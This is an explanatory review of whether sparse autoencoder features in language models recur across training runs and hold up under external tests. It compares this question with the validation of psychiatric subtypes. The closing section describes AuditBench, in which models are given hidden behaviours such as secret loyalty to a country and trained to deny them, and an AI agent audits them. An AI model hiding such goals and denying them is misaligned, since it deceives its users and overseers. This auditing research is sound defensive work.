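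Features from different runs can be more similar than chance and still have very little in common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) describes SAEs trained on financial data with five seeds. The matched features had an average similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.117 for random dictionaries. All 50 pairs of runs scored higher than any of 500 random comparisons, yet the best match among 3,200 pairs of features had a similarity of only 0.23. Although the dictionaries had almost nothing in common, the SAEs' effect on investment portfolios was consistent across seeds and time periods. An SAE can therefore be useful in the same way in every run without finding the same features.

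Random directions are also an easy null model to beat, as they were for Team Steer's clusters. Dictionaries trained on noise with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter test.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to match features twice, once by the encoder's directions, which determine when features are active, and once by the decoder's, which rebuild the activations. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. They chose that threshold because it excluded over 99 per cent of the features for which the two matchings disagreed. It is still fairly generous, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

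By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their features. That overlap is far above chance, because almost no random directions would pass the threshold in so many dimensions, but most of the dictionary depends on the seed. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. The blog post gives 53 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment, so the exact figure is uncertain. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

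The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. Overlap was also higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for those with the top-k rule.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied individual features by training 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

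p̂ = (other runs with a feature of similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

They called a feature stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The next table gives some of their results for different types of SAE.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
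| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

SAEs with the sparsity penalty are again the most stable, but they reconstruct the activations less well. An SAE can be more stable without reconstructing less well, though. JumpReLU reconstructs as well as top-k with 80 active features and has only a third as many unstable features.

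A third team ranked the types differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured agreement by the average similarity of all matched pairs. On Pythia 160M, top-k SAEs and a close variant scored highest of the seven types, at about 0.80. SAEs with the sparsity penalty did worse, perhaps partly because many of their features were rarely active and seldom matched, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary. The team also chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is close to the best their SAEs could do, not a typical result.

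The 0.80 is compatible with the much lower overlap of 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. The 0.80 is an average similarity, whereas the 30 per cent is a share of features. The 0.80 also comes from a smaller dictionary and was calculated without the encoder. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that someone has solved the problem.

Features that are active more often tend to be more stable. In the top-k SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched features had an average similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and usually responded to the surface of the text, such as a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable features.

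The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. The team replaced the model's activations with reconstructions that left out some features. Leaving out stable features harmed predictions much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to compensate for unstable features being active so rarely. This is some evidence that stable features are closer to the model's mechanism, but they were also very strongly active more often, so removing them may have changed the activations more.

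However, some features that don't recur have clear labels. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its counterpart under another seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have missed the Supreme Court feature.

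### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Features can keep changing long after the reconstruction error stops falling, which is when a researcher might stop training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between SAEs trained with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73.

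That was 2.44 times the chance level, so the chance level was about 0.30. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.61. This corrected score is easier to compare across networks of different sizes than a multiple of chance. Perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance in this network but more than 12 times chance in Llama 3 8B, where the chance level is 0.08.

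*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar delay. With little training, the reconstruction error seemed to have settled while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5 per cent of chance. With longer training, the dictionaries agreed better on feature directions, but agreement on when features were active and what they did was still weaker. Some of the instability in published results may therefore come from stopping training too soon.

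Longer training doesn't remove all of the instability, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### A larger dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, changed the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity using GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features.

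They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they contained information that it lacked. One such feature, from the dictionary with 1,536 features, was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3, and that SAE made larger errors on text containing the phrase. The smaller SAE probably had no room for the feature, so the feature's absence there is no evidence against it.

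Adding features that did have a close counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information already in the SAE. Replacing the counterparts with them worked better. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined those features.

Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, would describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, would need only one. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary because it uses fewer active features. If the network handles colour and shape separately, though, only the six features match its mechanism. The nine could still recur reliably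 whenever someone trained an SAE of that size.

To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary, treating them as activations. This "meta-SAE" broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

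The test shows that the parts carry information about the whole, but any SAE will break its input into parts, and this one explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Many of the parts closely resembled features in an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of similar size, which is better evidence that they aren't arbitrary. The team concludes that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit their task.

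### Is there a single dictionary to find?

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that a dictionary can be unique even when it has more features than dimensions. The result applies when every activation is a weighted sum of at most k features and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation. Enough samples then determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. In principle, SAEs that fit such data perfectly should find the same features.

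Song and colleagues use a version of this theorem to argue that top-k SAEs can be consistent. But for m features, it requires the data to include a particular set of

k × (m choose k)²

activations. For 16,384 features with 64 active at once, that is about 10³⁶³, far more than any text could supply. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. It also requires almost perfect reconstruction, and the comparable SAEs trained by Gerasimov and colleagues explained 89 per cent of the variance. Song and colleagues accept that their results on language models are evidence of approximate consistency and not a proof that the dictionary is unique.

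Researchers can use artificial data with known features to test whether runs that agree are likely to be right. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on 16 kinds of artificial data, and the methods that agreed most from seed to seed also came closest to the true features (a correlation of 0.90). Some correlation is inevitable, because two correct dictionaries must agree, but runs that agreed were evidently seldom wrong here. The data also fit the assumptions of SAEs exactly, since they were sums of a few features from a fixed list. Real activations may not be like that, and a method can give the same result repeatedly even when its assumptions are false, as clustering shows.

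An SAE can also recover the true features without learning the same dictionary in every run. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 dictionary entries on data with 80 true features, the best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With twice as many entries as features, each SAE could represent the same thing in several ways, and different runs learned different ones.

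Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a related explanation for unstable features in GPT-2. A position on a map can be given as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and south-east. Both pairs of directions cover the same plane. Two SAEs might likewise cover the same part of the activation space with different features. The subspace those features span would then recur, even though the individual features would not.

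To test this, the team took the unstable features of one SAE, found the directions that accounted for most of their variation, and checked how well those directions described the unstable features of other SAEs. The directions described those features almost as well as they described the original SAE's. But the shared subspace is large. By the team's measure, the unstable features occupied about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole activation space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of an arbitrary direction. So the finding only slightly narrows down where the unstable features lie.

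The team also built artificial data in which the explanation was true by design. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though all 20 were real. Failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that a feature is false. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this demonstrates one way instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model is unstable for the same reason.

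### When agreement comes from the method

Two runs can agree because of something they share other than the network's features, such as a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of a model, and they probably succeeded partly because the SAEs shared that seed.

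*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from nine Pythia models trained separately. Features in the middle layers had close counterparts in the other models' dictionaries, with average similarities between 0.91 and 0.93. Yet an SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than simply predicting their average would. It worked only after the researcher rotated those activations into the first model's coordinates, and the rotations needed were indistinguishable from random ones.

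Learned features would be unlikely to point in the same directions in two spaces randomly rotated relative to each other. A shared starting point for the SAEs could produce this combination, though there may be other explanations. Researchers could not have predicted from the high similarity scores that the SAEs would fail. To compare separately trained models, researchers need to align the models' activations or check whether matched features are active on the same text.

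Training details can also create agreement between runs. Liu tested resampling, a common technique that restarts inactive features. The similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 by epoch 10, and a team that measured stability then would have reported an excellent result. The similarity later fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu calls this "phantom consistency".

Even so, the method alone doesn't seem to explain most of the stability in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, leaving most features unstable. The features' labels could still score highly, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues, so stability can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when label scores can't. So far this comparison covers only one model, and it shows that stable features depend on what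 the network learned, not that the network uses them. Principal component axes would be even more stable, since calculating them doesn't depend on a random seed, but nobody takes this as proof that a network computes with them.

### Making dictionaries agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), one of several attempts to make SAEs more stable, studied models that process images. Ordinary top-k SAEs trained with different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.5, and changing 5 or 10 per cent of the images gave similar results. The team interprets this as half the concepts remaining and half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had shifted by 60 degrees. The similarities that Paulo and Belrose found in language models do fall into a high group and a low group, which fits the team's interpretation better.

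Fel and colleagues made their SAEs more stable by requiring each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA

Each row of A is an activation, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so each dictionary direction is a weighted average of activations. The results vary less because every run has to build its dictionary from the same activations. A relaxed version lets directions move slightly away from these averages, and it reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But some of the extra agreement comes from the restriction itself. Giving every run the same frozen random dictionary would produce perfect agreement, but that agreement would not be evidence about the network.

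Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

In top-k SAEs for Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. It also killed about 90 per cent of the features, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one of the SAEs. The number of recurring features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller improvement than the rise in the share.

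The surviving features also seemed better at steering the model. Adding a feature's direction to the activations moved the output towards the labelled concept in 13.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.3 per cent for the ordinary SAE. But only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid label and were tested, whereas all 300 from the ordinary SAE were. If the unlabelled features counted as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate would be 8.0 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that to future work.

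An ordinary SAE selects the active features in one quick calculation, which often doesn't find the best combination. Choi and colleagues' method searches for the best sparse combination for every activation before each update of the dictionary. It also discourages features that are active together from becoming too similar, and it doesn't restrict the dictionary to the data or shrink it. The method recovered the true features almost perfectly on all 16 kinds of artificial data. Ordinary top-k SAEs did well with 3,072 true features, but with 12,288 the similarity between their features and the true ones was only 0.18, compared with about 0.16 by chance. On real image and language models, the new method's dictionaries agreed with each other 17.6 per cent more than those of six types of SAE did on average.

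Gerasimov and colleagues made a stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. But that training also made some features less stable, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

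A stable dictionary is useful even if it is only one of several good descriptions, because researchers can reuse its labels and compare results across projects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an SAE's features as one valid approximate description among several. Song and colleagues also warn that consistent features can give plausible but false explanations.

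Keeping only stable features also tends to exclude rare ones. Song and colleagues worry that researchers will overlook features for minority groups, less widely used languages and rare behaviours. Deception may be one of these rare behaviours. If a deception feature is missing from a second dictionary, someone auditing the model could check whether a combination of that dictionary's features picks out the same texts. The auditor would need to choose the combination on one set of texts and test it on another, to rule out a chance match.

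## What counts as evidence from outside the discovery data?

Null models and repeated runs both use the kind of data in which researchers found the structure. External validation uses other evidence, such as whether patients later recovered or how a language model behaves after an edit. In psychiatry, Robins and Guze proposed in 1970 that researchers should validate a diagnosis in five phases: clinical description, laboratory studies, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* notes that only description and delimitation are steps in a method, while the other three are kinds of evidence.

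Psychiatric diagnoses have not met these criteria well. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (2009) reports that no laboratory finding is specific to any psychiatric disorder and that patients usually qualify for more than one diagnosis. Many diagnoses change over time, for example from major depression to bipolar disorder, and members of one family may have quite different disorders. The paper adds that Robins and Guze assumed from the start that disorders are discrete.

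According to *Suicide in DSM-5*, Kendler and colleagues later gave most weight to whether a disorder runs in families, whether the diagnosis is stable, what course the illness takes and how it responds to treatment. The paper applies these standards to a proposed "suicide behavior disorder" and finds considerable support for it. Suicide attempts run in families, the risk of another attempt is highest soon after the first, and several treatments help. But all of this could also be true if people differed only by degree in their tendency to attempt suicide.

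### How much half a trait predicts

External evidence is worth more when it could easily have gone against the claim. A difference between groups on a related variable, the check that 88 per cent of the autism studies ran, could hardly have failed in many cases. Suppose that a trait follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 with some outcome, and that a researcher cuts the curve at its mean. The halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on the trait, so on the outcome they differ by

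0.3 × 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

With 100 people in each half, a t-test would typically give t = 3.5 and a p-value below 0.001, although there are no groups. The label "high" or "low" has a correlation of 0.24 with the outcome, so it explains 5.7 per cent of the outcome's variance, while the trait itself explains 9 per cent. Cutting the curve therefore loses more than a third of the trait's predictive power.

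Predicting a later outcome is somewhat harder. If researchers measure symptoms and anxiety on the same day, a bad mood may affect both, and measuring the outcome later removes that explanation. But the arithmetic is the same for an outcome measured five years later, provided the correlation is still 0.3. Death within 28 days, also a later outcome, differed between sepsis groups wherever the boundaries were drawn.

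A difference in how groups respond to treatment is even harder to produce by accident. Testing for one requires comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, so that any difference in the groups' outlook without treatment cancels out. Drysdale's results for magnetic stimulation covered only patients who received it, so they can't show whether one group responded better to the treatment or would have improved more anyway. Estimating a difference in benefit between two groups also takes four times as many patients as estimating a difference of the same size between two averages, because it compares four averages, each from half as many people. As with the depression biotypes, the difference could still reflect a continuum.

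Researchers who want to show that the groups matter can test whether the label predicts better than the continuous scores it came from. They can fit

outcome = a + b × score + c × label

and see whether c differs from zero, or compare the predictions of the label and the score in new patients. For the halved trait, c would be zero on average if the outcome rises in a straight line.

The result can reverse when the groups are real. Suppose two equally large groups each have a standard deviation of 1, their centres are 3 units apart, and true membership explains 9 per cent of the outcome's variance. A cut midway between the centres puts 6.7 per cent of people in the wrong group. The resulting label explains 6.8 per cent of the variance, compared with 6.2 per cent for a straight line through the scores. Only a very large study would detect so small a difference.

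A label calculated from the scores can't contain information that the scores lack, so a flexible enough curve through the scores will always predict the outcome as well as the label does. Researchers can still learn from the comparison whether the outcome changes in a step or along a slope. If the outcome follows a smooth curve, the label can look useful beside a straight-line model, so the continuous model should be able to fit curves.

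### Trauma biotypes that did not predict symptoms

In *Brain-Based Biotypes of Psychiatric Vulnerability in the Acute Aftermath of Trauma* (2021), Stevens and colleagues clustered recent trauma survivors by their brain activity during tasks that measured reactions to threat and reward and the ability to hold back a response. The review *Neuroimaging of posttraumatic stress disorder in adults and youth* reports that they found three clusters in 69 people and again in 77 others from the same project. People in the cluster with strong reactions to both threat and reward went on to have the worst symptoms of anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) over six months.

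In *Evaluating the Evidence for Brain-Based Biotypes of Psychiatric Vulnerability*, Ben-Zion, Spiller and colleagues (2023) applied the same analysis to 130 other trauma survivors, with the original team's help. They scanned people one month after the trauma and assessed symptoms at one, six and 14 months. This time they found four clusters. According to a commentary in the same journal, *Replicating Predictive Cluster-Based Imaging Biotypes After Trauma*, three of them resembled the originals in some ways, including a group that reacted strongly to threat and reward. But cluster membership did not predict PTSD or anxiety at six or 14 months, and the best clustering did not fit the data significantly better than a null model without clusters.

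So the new clusters partly resembled the original ones but showed no sign of predicting symptoms, which was what had made the originals interesting. The original evidence for that prediction was also weaker than the use of two samples suggests. Stevens and colleagues had found the clusters in each sample separately but pooled the samples to test the link with symptoms, so nobody had yet replicated the link.

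The new study does not conclusively refute the original finding. It had no task that measured holding back a response, so it lacked one of the original inputs, and its other tasks differed too. It excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of PTSD, whom the original study had included. It was also so small that, if the four clusters were equal in size, a true difference of 0.48 standard deviations between two of them would reach significance only about half the time. Ben-Zion and colleagues conclude that the biotypes may not generalise to other populations, and the data support no stronger conclusion.

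### Dictionary features against raw activations

Each kind of external evidence has a rough counterpart for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| Evidence | Patient subtype | Dictionary feature |
|---|---|---|
| Related variable | The groups differ in anxiety | The feature predicts a known property of the text |
| New conditions | The groups differ in a later outcome | The prediction holds for a different kind of text |
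| Intervention | The groups respond differently to a drug | Editing the feature changes the model's output |
| Beyond the scores | The label predicts better than the measurements | The features predict better than the raw activations |

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack, just as a subtype label can't add information to the scores it was derived from. Features could still help when examples are scarce or faulty, because a probe trained on a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn quirks of the sample than one trained on thousands of activation values.

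In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained directly on a model's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one statement followed from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at the last token. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression. For the other probes, they used five methods ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

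The team then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and applied it to test data. This prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test. With plenty of data, the team picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful gain with few training examples or unbalanced classes. When the team flipped some of the training labels or changed the kind of text, they compared an SAE probe only with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

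Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one data set, using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the baseline combine tokens too, by learning which ones to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used only the last token.

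Some individual features did well on the original tasks but failed on new text. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). On French translations its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. This refutes the label more than the feature, which may still be a good detector of the English words. Tests on English text alone would not have revealed the problem with the label.

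A feature can also predict a property for reasons unrelated to its meaning. One that responds to strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78. Another, active mainly on punctuation, separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts in the data set more often ended in a full stop.

Kantamneni and colleagues found one result that looks better for SAEs. A single feature from a dictionary of a million features was active on ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the labels seemed to be wrong, since three language models voting on 1,000 sentences disagreed with 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the single feature beat a probe with 128 features, which beat logistic regression on the activations.

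That advantage is plausible, since a feature learned without the labels can't absorb their errors. But a comparison on sentences with wrong labels favours any classifier that disagrees with the labels. Copying the labels would score zero on those sentences, and tossing a coin would score 50 per cent. The feature was about as accurate as logistic regression over all the sentences, so it must have done worse where the labels were right. The team also found the mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

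### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind chose a task with an obvious use, detecting whether someone is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They expected probes on a few SAE features to generalize better to new kinds of request than a probe on all the activations, because the latter might rely on incidental details.

They used harmful and harmless requests, and made both kinds harder to recognise. They added jailbreaks, text designed to get round a chatbot's refusals, to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test requests came from different sources than the 4,046 training examples and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

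An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations scored an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 features could, and they worked on unseen requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Further training the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

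Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, using all the features at once, the AUROC on new kinds of request was still about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than with the original activations. Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or it may represent misleading cues as cleanly as useful ones, in which case restricting a probe to a few features would not keep it from relying on the misleading ones.

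The features did help the team find a mistake in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two sources of data seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the probes, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the problem without the SAE, but they aren't sure.

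After these results, the team made research on SAEs a lower priority. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the outcome as one of several reasons to scale back attempts to reverse-engineer AI models. But the linear probe, which worked almost perfectly, also reads the model's internal activations, so the result counts against this dictionary's way of dividing up the activations, not against looking inside the model.

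### Detecting a concept and causing it

Steering usually adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation, w is the direction and α sets the strength. If w is a feature for baseball, the model should start to write about baseball. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult cases in which a related word appears in a different sense.

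For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does an incoherent answer about baseball.

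| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
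| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detects concepts as well as anything in the table but is the worst at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, draw on a point from brain imaging that can explain this. Weights that are good at detecting a signal don't necessarily show where the signal is. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise and a second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second a large weight. Adding that direction to the activations will therefore change the second measurement, even though it contains no signal.

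The two SAE rows differ in whether the feature was chosen by its label or by its performance on examples. The feature with the matching label was often not the best detector of the concept, even though the concepts came from the SAE's own labels, which should have been an advantage. Choosing by performance raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas.

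Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up by labelling features with the tags people attach to their questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and seldom active in others, then kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs from each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though usually still less well than prompting.

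This is good evidence that some SAE features are much better at steering than AxBench suggested. It is weaker evidence that they match LoRA, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts rather than these tags. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. One step in the selection kept features with a high "output score", which estimates how well a feature will steer, but leaving that step out made only a modest difference. So features that matched the tags in existing text also tended to make the model write about those subjects, which matching alone doesn't guarantee.

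SAEs have done better than the alternatives on some other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which removing SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes rather niche, since an SAE probably captures a concept this simple easily.

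### What an intervention establishes

A direction can change the output when researchers add it, even if the model doesn't normally use it. Take an imaginary model whose activations have three entries, A, B and C. On cheerful text A and C are both 1, on gloomy text both are −1, and B is always 0. The later layers ignore A and set the cheerfulness of the output to B + C. A researcher who proposes the direction (1, 1, 0) as the model's "cheerfulness feature" would get these results:

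- Detection: A + B is 1 for every cheerful text and −1 for every gloomy one.
- Steering: adding three times the direction to gloomy activations changes (−1, 0, −1) to (2, 3, −1), and cheerfulness rises from −1 to 2.
- Removal: taking the direction out of cheerful activations changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and cheerfulness falls from 1 to 0.5.

The feature passes all three tests, but the model uses only C. Detection works because of A, which no later layer uses, and the edits work because of B, which never varies in ordinary text. The researcher could discover this by setting A alone to zero, which would change nothing, or by noticing that the edits produce values of B that the model never produces on its own.

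Strong steering makes such effects more likely because it pushes activations far from their usual values. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage", but they also argue that it can confirm a label because it is a causal experiment. Steering can confirm that a feature has the effect its label describes, but not that the model normally relies on that feature.

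Ablation, which removes a feature by setting it to zero, comes closer to testing that. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that steering a few features may change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Removing the concept completely requires finding all of them. If ablation has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

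SAEBench includes eight measures of SAE quality, two of which rely on ablation. In one, researchers train a probe on biased examples so that it confuses profession with gender, then remove the SAE features most related to gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. In the other, they remove the features related to one category and check that probes for other categories still work. Both tests apply probes to stored activations without running the rest of the language model, so they can show whether an SAE isolates a concept in a few features, but not whether the model uses those features.

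Both scores turned out to be poor measures even of that. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested them on artificial activations with known features, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect dictionary built from the true features. With ten features removed, the bias test ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score lower on the bias test (rank correlation −0.64). The other ablation score, with ten features removed, was almost unrelated to how close an SAE was to the true features (−0.03). On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

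Probing was more trustworthy. When probes had to detect a true feature from a single SAE feature, their scores had a correlation of 0.70 with dictionary quality. For true features so rare that the SAE was not expected to learn them, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. The most reliable measure on real models was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Repeating it with new random seeds changed the score by only about 0.002.

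However, an SAE can score almost perfectly on probing when its directions only partly match the true ones. With 16 features per probe, probes on nearly every trained SAE detected single true features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Most of SAEBench's measures were also poor at distinguishing SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings. On several measures, the best-scoring of four settings changed with the random seed used in training.

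### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether a tool helps anyone find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

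The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active features at each token, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme.

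| What the agent could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote many prompts for it to answer as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

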